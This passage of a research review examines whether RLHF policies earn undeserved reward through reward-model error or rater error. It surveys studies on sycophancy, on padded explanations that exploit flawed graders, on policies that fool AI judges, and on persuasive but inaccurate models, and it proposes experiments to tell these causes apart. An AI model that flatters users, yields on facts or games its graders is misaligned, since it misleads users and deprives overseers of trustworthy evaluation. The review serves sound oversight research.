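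Wei and colleagues saw the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

These trends are not evidence that rater error grows with model size. PaLM's base models were trained only to predict text, so no rater had rewarded them for agreeing. The questions also have no correct answers, which leaves R* undefined. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, in which case the test partly measures reading comprehension.

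The trend also did not appear in OpenAI's base models. Yao and colleagues describe a 2023 rerun of the language-research questions by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found these models at most very slightly sycophantic. Only some later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. So size alone does not make a base model agree, and the rise in the Anthropic and PaLM models may depend on how their developers trained them. Even so, Shapira and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe sycophancy as tending to rise with scale.

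A second test by Wei and colleagues, which does have correct answers, consists of 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without a user's opinion in the prompt, all the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the models on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. Afterward, the larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly, whatever the user thought. The smallest model began to accept all of them, perhaps because it had never been able to tell true claims from false ones. This fits the less-to-gain hypothesis, provided that training favors the truth. The larger models already had the knowledge to resist the user, but they used it only after such training.

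### Larger models that hold their ground

Later studies mostly find that larger models resist pressure from users better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In one scenario, the researchers assigned the model a debate position and the user kept disagreeing with it. In the others, the user asked questions that assumed a stereotype or a false fact, then defended the assumption. GPT-4o judged when the model gave way.

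| Average number of turns before giving way | Debate | Stereotype | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 14 billion | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 72 billion | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct, 70 billion | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

The huge gain in debates is the least relevant to true quality. The researchers had told the model to keep its position on topics where reasonable people differ, so larger models may just have followed the instruction better. On false facts, where there is a right answer, the gains were much smaller, and Qwen2.5 barely improved beyond 14 billion parameters.

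The two Llama Instruct models also come from different releases, so newer training may explain part of their difference. The base models are both Llama 3.1, so they don't have this problem. On false facts, the 8-billion-parameter version held out for 1.59 turns and the 70-billion-parameter version for 2.40. Neither was trained with RLHF, so human raters did not cause this improvement.

Some of the failures on false facts probably happened because the models didn't know the facts were false. When Hong and colleagues asked the models directly about false assumptions the models had failed to challenge, they recognized between 51% and 75% of them as false.

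*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) removed most of this ignorance by testing each model version only on questions that it could answer and on which it initially preferred the correct option. The study covered 56 versions of open models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It then added a sentence in favor of a wrong option. Averaged over all the models, an expert's endorsement reversed the preference 55% of the time, a very confident user's 47%, and a very unsure user's 17%.

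Larger instruction-tuned models gave way less often than smaller ones, whether they had held the answer loosely or firmly. Base models showed no clear trend with size. One reason is that the correct answer's lead over the wrong one grew more with size in tuned models. When De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest model in each family, the median lead grew by 7.7 natural-log units for tuned models and 2.9 for base models. Larger tuned models were also slightly harder to push, while larger base models were slightly easier to push, which offset part of their larger lead.

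Tuning had opposite effects at different sizes. De Marez and colleagues measured how often each model gave way under the kind of pressure that worked best on it. The tuned version gave way less often than its base model in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. If tuning mainly taught models to please users, and larger models learned this better, the exceptions should have been among the largest models.

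That counts against a simple version of the harder-to-check hypothesis, but the test covers only part of what raters might reward. It put the pressure in the same prompt as the question, whereas Yao and colleagues found that later training makes models drop answers they have already given. De Marez and colleagues also tested developers' finished models, and developers may use different training recipes at different sizes.

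A model can hold firm without being honest. Yao and colleagues point out that a large lead protects a model's wrong answers from correction as well as its right ones. A larger model could be harder to convince when a user correctly objects to a mistake, and a rater might take its persistence for knowledge. Neither study asked people whether they would have approved the answers.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

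A wrong answer can mislead a rater only if the model gives one. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates avoidant responses, such as refusals or text that doesn't answer the question, from correct and incorrect ones. It tests 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule.

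Newer and larger models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many of the ones they stopped avoiding. In the GPT family, size and training changed together, so Zhou and colleagues also compared LLaMA and BLOOM models with tuned versions of the same size. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and were wrong much more often. Among the untuned models, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute, so size contributed as well.

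Human feedback can't fully explain the effect of tuning. Meta used RLHF on the LLaMA chat models, but the tuned BLOOM models learned from a collection of tasks instead of people's preferences. Zhou and colleagues note that tuning has usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain. Raters who dislike hedging would add to that pressure.

When a model refuses less often, raters can accept more errors even if they judge each answer as well as before. In the next invented example, raters accept 40% of incorrect answers and no avoidant ones.

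| Invented figures, out of 100 responses | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 50 |
| Avoidant | 60 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 45 |
| Accepted errors | 8 | 18 |

The newer model is more accurate but produces more than twice as many errors that people accept. The false positive rate depends on what counts as a wrong answer. It is 40% for both models if only incorrect answers count, but 10% for the older model and 36% for the newer one if avoidant responses count too. A study across sizes has to report avoidant responses separately, because a change in how often the policy answers may otherwise look like a change in how well it fools people.

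Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to label responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Participants often accepted incorrect answers. They could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't become more suspicious as questions got harder. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check.

The main results show that people miss many errors and that larger, tuned models give more wrong answers for people to miss. Because the results break down people's mistakes by question difficulty rather than model size, they do not show that an individual wrong answer from a larger model is more convincing or more likely to be missed. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and none of them used tools or the long reasoning that is now common.

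### Persuasion and its cost in accuracy

Evidence about persuasiveness comes from a much larger experiment on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 language models and 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers told each model to persuade people of a given position. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100, between people who had such a conversation and people who did not. Another AI model, which the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of the models' claims.

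Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. Because developers tune their models differently, the researchers gave a set of open models identical conversational training, and among these the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that developers had tuned themselves, size made no reliable difference.

| Comparison | Persuasion, points | Claims rated accurate, percentage points |
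|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, identical tuning | +1.83 | Rises with size |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

With identical tuning, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, which matches half of what each hypothesis predicts. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared when post-training changed. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are about the same size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points their fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

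The row on reward models describes the setup closest to RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This selection changed people's opinions more, so it was not just exploiting faults in the reward model. With the reward model, the smaller Llama became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller, averaging 0.63 points, for models that developers had already tuned, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less.

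The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. Models persuaded people most when they packed in facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy apparently fell as a side effect of producing so many claims. Something similar could happen in RLHF if raters reward detailed answers and seldom check the details. The policy would become less accurate without being rewarded for the falsehoods themselves.

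Experiments on persuading voters provide only indirect evidence about raters. The experiments instructed models to persuade, which RLHF does not normally do. Participants gave their opinions on political questions, many of which have no correct answer, and nobody asked them to find mistakes or paid them for accuracy. A change of opinion is also not necessarily an error, since 81% of the claims across the experiments were accurate and a good argument should change people's minds. A rater can also approve a well-written answer without being persuaded by it, or reject a persuasive one after checking a source.

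### Can people still judge the strongest models?

None of these studies measures what the two hypotheses disagree about, which is how many wrong answers raters accept from policies of different sizes.

| Study | Does training stay the same as size changes? | What did people judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Broadly, within each series of PaLM models | Nothing |
| Hong and colleagues | No for the Llama Instruct pair; uncertain for Qwen2.5 | A sample, to check the AI judge |
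| De Marez and colleagues | Uncertain, because developers chose the recipes | Nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues | No for GPT; broadly for the BLOOM models | Correctness, reported by question difficulty |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes for the uniformly tuned models; no for the others | Their own political opinions |

For factual questions within a model's knowledge, the better-controlled results favor the less-to-gain hypothesis. Larger models know more, and after tuning they abandon correct answers less readily. But a policy with more knowledge still needs a reward for using it, and larger models are not always more accurate once developers apply their own tuning. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time when told to persuade, while the much older GPT-3.5's rate was about 13 percentage points lower.

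There is little evidence on how model size affects raters' mistakes when the work is near the limit of what they can check. Research reported by UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, but this finding does not compare model sizes. No study from 2026 appears to have given the same raters wrong answers from several sizes of current model and counted how many they accepted. This evidence is missing partly because researchers need to know the correct answers to count raters' mistakes, and those answers are hardest to obtain for work that few people can check.

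## Experiments that could tell the two failures apart

To find out why a policy earns undeserved reward, researchers need to measure all three scores on the same answers and then change one suspected cause at a time. No published study with human raters appears to have done both. The design below combines methods that researchers have mostly tried separately.

### Scoring the same answers three ways

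The task must have known answers that raters can still get wrong in the time they have. For programming problems, a large set of hidden tests can supply R*. For questions about a long passage, readers without a time limit can determine the answers in advance.

During RLHF, the researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at set distances from the starting policy. Every checkpoint answers the same several hundred questions, none of which appeared in training. Each answer then gets three verdicts:

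- The reward model approves it if its score is above a cut-off that the researchers chose on ordinary answers and never move.
- Fresh raters approve or reject it under the original conditions, with the same time limit, sources and instructions as the raters who supplied the training labels.
- The known answer or the hidden tests determine whether it is correct.

The original rating conditions matter because R_human is a judgment made under particular limits. An expert with plenty of time would come closer to measuring R*, and some of the rater error would then be counted as reward-model error. The researchers should also compare the three verdicts answer by answer, because errors can cancel out in averages. They should look separately at answers that the reward model has begun to approve since the last checkpoint, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did with grading criteria, because these answers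 show what the policy is currently learning.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how measuring true quality throughout training can reveal exploitation of a grader. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a small access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The program's input has ten features and 124,416 possible combinations, so they could calculate exactly which features settled any case. They trained the model against deliberately flawed graders, while an exact grader scored every answer in the background. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to add irrelevant features to its explanations. That grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to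 0.87.

They also tested each grader before training, on prepared pairs of better and worse explanations. A grader's selection error is the share of pairs in which it prefers the worse explanation, with ties counting as half. It was 21% for the grader that missed padding and 50%, which is chance level, for one that checked only the final decision. Together with a measure of leniency and a short trial run, selection error predicted the kind of failure each grader would cause, but did not reliably predict its size. The study had no human raters, but researchers could calculate the same figures for raters and reward models before training any policy.

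### Crossing the labels with the reward model

The three scores show where the gap is but not what would close it, so the researchers train four policies from the same starting point. Two learn from ordinary raters' labels and two from the labels of an oracle, which applies the known answers. In each pair, one policy trains against a small, fixed reward model and the other against a large one that the researchers often retrain on fresh labels. Even with the oracle, a reward model still has to learn from labels, whereas Wen and colleagues' control used correctness itself as the reward.

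In the table, the gap is training reward minus true quality.

| Training run | If reward-model error causes the gap | If rater error causes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rater labels, small fixed reward model | Large gap; fresh raters reject many high-reward answers | Large gap; fresh raters approve the same wrong answers |
| Rater labels, large refreshed reward model | Gap mostly closes | Gap remains and may grow slightly |
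| Oracle labels, small fixed reward model | Gap remains | Gap mostly closes |
| Oracle labels, large refreshed reward model | Gap mostly closes | Gap mostly closes |

Real results will probably be mixed, as in this invented example.

| Invented figures, out of 100 answers | Reward model approves | Fresh raters approve | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater labels, small fixed reward model | 80 | 66 | 50 | 30 |
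| Rater labels, large refreshed reward model | 76 | 74 | 56 | 20 |
| Oracle labels, small fixed reward model | 74 | 64 | 60 | 14 |
| Oracle labels, large refreshed reward model | 72 | 70 | 68 | 4 |

With rater labels, the better reward model cuts reward-model error from 14 points to 2, but rater error rises from 16 to 18, so the gap closes by only 10 points. Oracle labels close it by 16 points with either reward model and add more correct answers, so rater error is the larger problem here. A team that looked only at raters' approval would choose the second policy over the fourth, although the fourth gives 12 more correct answers.

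A reward model trained on oracle labels is not trained to predict raters' scores, so the difference between its scores and theirs does not measure its errors. For those two runs, the relevant comparison is between training reward and true quality.

The two factors may also interact. If the larger reward model raises true quality with oracle labels but lowers it with rater labels, it has probably learned some of the raters' mistakes that the smaller one did not.

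*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in a simulation. A large language model, the gold judge, acted as the labeler, and smaller judges learned to copy it. Policies trained against judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern, with training reward rising while the gold score fell. Other judges reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained against these did very well with the gold judge, but by exploiting its weaknesses. Their answers also fooled another AI judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred one small policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. With a better copy of the labeler, the policies had exploited the labeler instead of the copy. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the gold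 judge about equally well on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would have given little warning.

Studies of AI graders have also tested each factor separately. Mahmoud and colleagues improved the grader but kept the flawed criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, reports a comparison that changed the criteria. In that comparison, policies trained with criteria written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for the alternative.

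The oracle's labels should differ from the raters' only in lacking their systematic mistakes. An oracle that only marks answers right or wrong can't rank two wrong answers, so both sets of labels should leave out such pairs. Raters also make random mistakes, which make a reward model harder to train. If individual raters disagree with the majority on 20% of answers, the researchers can flip 20% of the oracle's labels at random. Otherwise, some of the benefit of oracle labels would come from their consistency, and the experiment would overstate the effect of systematic rater error.

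### Checking the reward model with new labels

A cheaper test is to have new raters label the highest-reward answers, retrain the reward model on their labels, and train the policy again. If the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model, the raters will reject many of these answers and the new policy should stop producing them. If the raters approve the answers, retraining will change little.

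In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the first policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while every method that relabeled and restarted from the original policy kept the score positive. The average scores of the proxy and gold reward models also grew closer, but their distributions still differed for policies far from the original. Researchers should therefore deliberately sample the highest-reward answers, since an average over ordinary ones can look fine.

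This test can't detect rater error unless the researchers also know R*. After only one round, they may also mistake reward model error for rater error, because the gap could persist if the new policy stops exploiting one flaw in the reward model and finds another.

Researchers can also score the policy with a second reward model trained on different labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model, and scored them with the second. If only the first model's score keeps rising, the policy is exploiting something peculiar to that model. The researchers warn that the two models may fail in related ways, as the members of an ensemble do.

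Splitting the data by rater is more informative. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break a label down as

label = true value + item difficulty + rater's own bias + passing noise

Rating errors can come from a rater's own bias, temporary noise, or item difficulty. A rater without medical knowledge may be biased and consistently reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. A tired rater who gives two different verdicts on the same easy claim adds noise. Difficult items mislead nearly everyone. A reward model trained on a second group's labels can expose the first group's biases, especially if the second group has different expertise. It can't expose errors caused by item difficulty, because both groups make them. Persuasive wrong answers probably cause errors of this kind.

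### Letting people choose the answers directly

Researchers can select answers without the reward model. They sample eight answers to each question, have several people vote on them and keep the winner. The reward model then picks its own winner from the same eight. Researchers check both winners against the known answers and have other raters judge them. If the winners chosen by vote contain persuasive errors, raters' judgments alone are enough to cause the problem. If only the reward model's winners contain such errors, the problem comes from the reward model.

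Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 65% of wrong answers but only 48% of correct ones. Keeping only the approved answers would lower accuracy from 50% to about 42%, even with no reward model involved.

The raters who vote can't also provide the final verdicts, because their mistakes helped to choose the winners. The bigger limitation is that people can't read thousands of answers per question. Best-of-8 adds a KL divergence of at most about 1.2, while Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers reached 14 and 18. A harmless result at 1.2 is weak evidence about higher divergences, where a policy may produce misleading answers that the starting policy almost never writes. Researchers could reach higher divergences by drawing the eight answers from a trained checkpoint, but that checkpoint has already adapted to some reward model.

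### Helping the raters

If raters approve a wrong answer after three minutes but reject it after an hour, or after reading a critique, the limits on their judgment caused the mistake. Researchers can test this by giving some raters more time, sources or AI help and keeping the original conditions for the rest. Both groups also need to rate correct answers, because help that makes raters reject everything would lower the false positive rate too.

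Early results with AI critiques were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries. People found deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. With critiques, they also found something to criticize in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether people were accepting bad critiques, the researchers asked those who had written the misleading summaries to judge the raters' criticisms. They judged 71% of the criticisms made with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so raters had not become much less careful.

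In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. Some of that difference arises because the answers reviewed with critiques were ones the critic had flagged. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

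More recent studies found that help can create new errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right. Participants became more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones, after doing online research. In another experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

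*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of help with fact-checking. On 280 sentences where an AI checker was unsure, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. When the checker's verdict was correct, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict led raters to repeat its mistakes.

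Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of such help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight sets of tasks. One kind of help offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, and the other split the task into parts, many of which the AI had already filled in. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was correct.

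| Accuracy of three raters together | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided task, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided task, questions the AI got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, and the two kinds of help used different AI models, so the table can't establish which kind is safer. Still, it shows why a test of rater error has to report results separately for answers that the helper misjudges. If the helper misses the same flaws as the policy, assisted raters will keep approving those answers, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that raters' limits were not the problem.

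Critiquing a critique may be easier than judging the original answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment on mathematics from China's university entrance exam, where the AI answered 46% of questions correctly. People were correct 53% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued critiques. Nearly half the verdicts were still wrong, so this method could reveal some rater error but could not serve as R*.

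### Changing the size of the policy

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to critique, although the models' ability to critique their own work improved faster. They had trained the models on human examples and did not know whether reinforcement learning would change the trend.

Researchers could train policies of several sizes with the same recipe and reward model, then have the same raters judge all of them under the same conditions. They would report accepted errors on all questions and the false positive rate on questions that every policy got wrong. If the raters use an AI critic, it has to stay the same too, because a better critic might hide the effect of a more persuasive policy.

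Questions that every size gets wrong are few and unusually hard, so the result may not apply to ordinary questions.

### What could spoil the comparison

The dispute over Wen and colleagues' shortened passages shows how easily a policy or reward model can lack the text it needs. Before training, researchers should test whether a capable solver can answer from exactly the text the policy receives and, separately, from exactly the text the reward model receives. If the solver fails either test, the results will reflect the missing text as well as the two failures.

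A thousand training steps against two reward models can produce very different KL divergences, so the four policies should be compared at equal divergence as well as at the end of training. Training also has to run long enough for exploitation to appear, because a short run could make a flawed judge look safe. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with eight biases planted in AI judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

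A policy that improves with training makes most of its remaining mistakes on hard questions, so the researchers should calculate the false positive rate only on questions that all four policies get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with their two policies.

Raters can improve during a study. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output made raters less accurate. If raters judge early checkpoints first and late ones afterward, their improvement could hide an increase in the policy's persuasiveness. Each session should therefore mix answers from all checkpoints and runs, and no rater should see the same question twice. Giving the same few answers to new raters throughout the study would show whether standards were drifting.

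**Imperfect oracles.** Hidden tests can pass a faulty program. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit in which 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, accepted an incorrect fix. A rater who rejects such a fix is right, but the experiment counts the rejection as a mistake, and a policy trained on the oracle's labels may learn to exploit the tests. Experts should recheck a sample of answers where raters and oracle disagree, and a smaller sample where they agree, because both can be wrong.

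For advice or creative writing, there may be no single R*. Chew and colleagues offer a way to test whether one shared truth fits a set of labels better than several individual truths. If individual truths fit better, researchers could compare each rater's quick verdict with the same rater's verdict after more time and information. This would measure errors caused by haste but miss mistaken beliefs that the rater still holds after thinking it over.

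### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 55%. Wen and colleagues' starting rates on the reading task were 41% and 47%, so 45% is a realistic baseline. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of wrong answers needed from each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

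= 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 389

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and each answer gets one independent judgment. The comparison requires about 780 judgments of wrong answers. Raters would soon notice if every answer were wrong, so the experiment also includes an equal number of correct answers, which brings the total to about 1,560 judgments.

| Change in false positive rate | Wrong answers needed from each policy |
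|---|---|
| 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' task-specific setting | 64 |
| 45% to 55% | 389 |
| 45% to 50% | 1,562 |

To estimate the effect of oracle labels in the crossed design, researchers compare the two runs that use them with the two that don't. Because this comparison uses all four runs, 195 wrong answers per run are enough to detect an average difference of 10 points. Testing whether a better reward model has a different effect with rater labels than with oracle labels takes four times as many, about 777 per run. Adding correct answers brings the total to roughly 6,200 judgments. At three minutes each, they would take 310 hours, about twice the hours of Wen and colleagues' human study, and cost at most $19,000 at that study's top rate of $3 per reading judgment.

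The experiment also needs enough questions that all four policies get wrong. In the invented example, the best policy gets 32% of questions wrong, so all four can share mistakes on at most 32% of them. Finding even 195 such questions would require a pool of at least 610, and probably many more.

Judgments by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater judged 20 wrong answers from a single run, and those verdicts had a correlation of 0.05, the required sample size would nearly double. Mixing the runs within each session avoids most of this problem, because a lenient rater then raises every run's false positive rate. Collecting several votes per answer is useful for the table of three verdicts, but spreading the same votes over more answers gives a better estimate of the false positive rate.

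More judgments can't make up for too few training runs. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models, settings and random seeds, the grader that missed padding did harm every time, but the amount varied. Training three policies in each cell and judging a third as many answers from each would be better than training only one, which might be unusual.

### Which remedy each outcome favors

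| Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Raters reject the wrong answers that earn reward, and the better reward model closes the gap | Use a larger reward model with fresh labels, and stop training earlier until it is ready |
| Raters approve those answers, and only oracle labels close the gap | Give raters more time, evidence or expertise, and use automatic checks where they exist |
| Each change closes part of the gap | Improve both, starting with the labels |
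| The better reward model lowers true quality with rater labels but raises it with oracle labels | Correct the labels before improving the reward model, and optimize less in the meantime |
| The gap remains even with oracle labels and the better reward model | Look for missing context or a faulty oracle; if there is neither, reward known answers directly |
| True quality rises, but raters accept more of the remaining errors even with oracle labels | Train the policy to write answers that people can check |

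If the labels are the problem, a fifth run can use the large, refreshed reward model with labels from raters who had a particular kind of help. This can show whether that help is worth paying for. McAleese and colleagues considered this kind of comparison the ideal test of their critic but found it too expensive. In the invented example, ordinary labels lead to 56 correct answers and oracle labels to 68. If labels from assisted raters led to 65, the help would have recovered three quarters of the difference.
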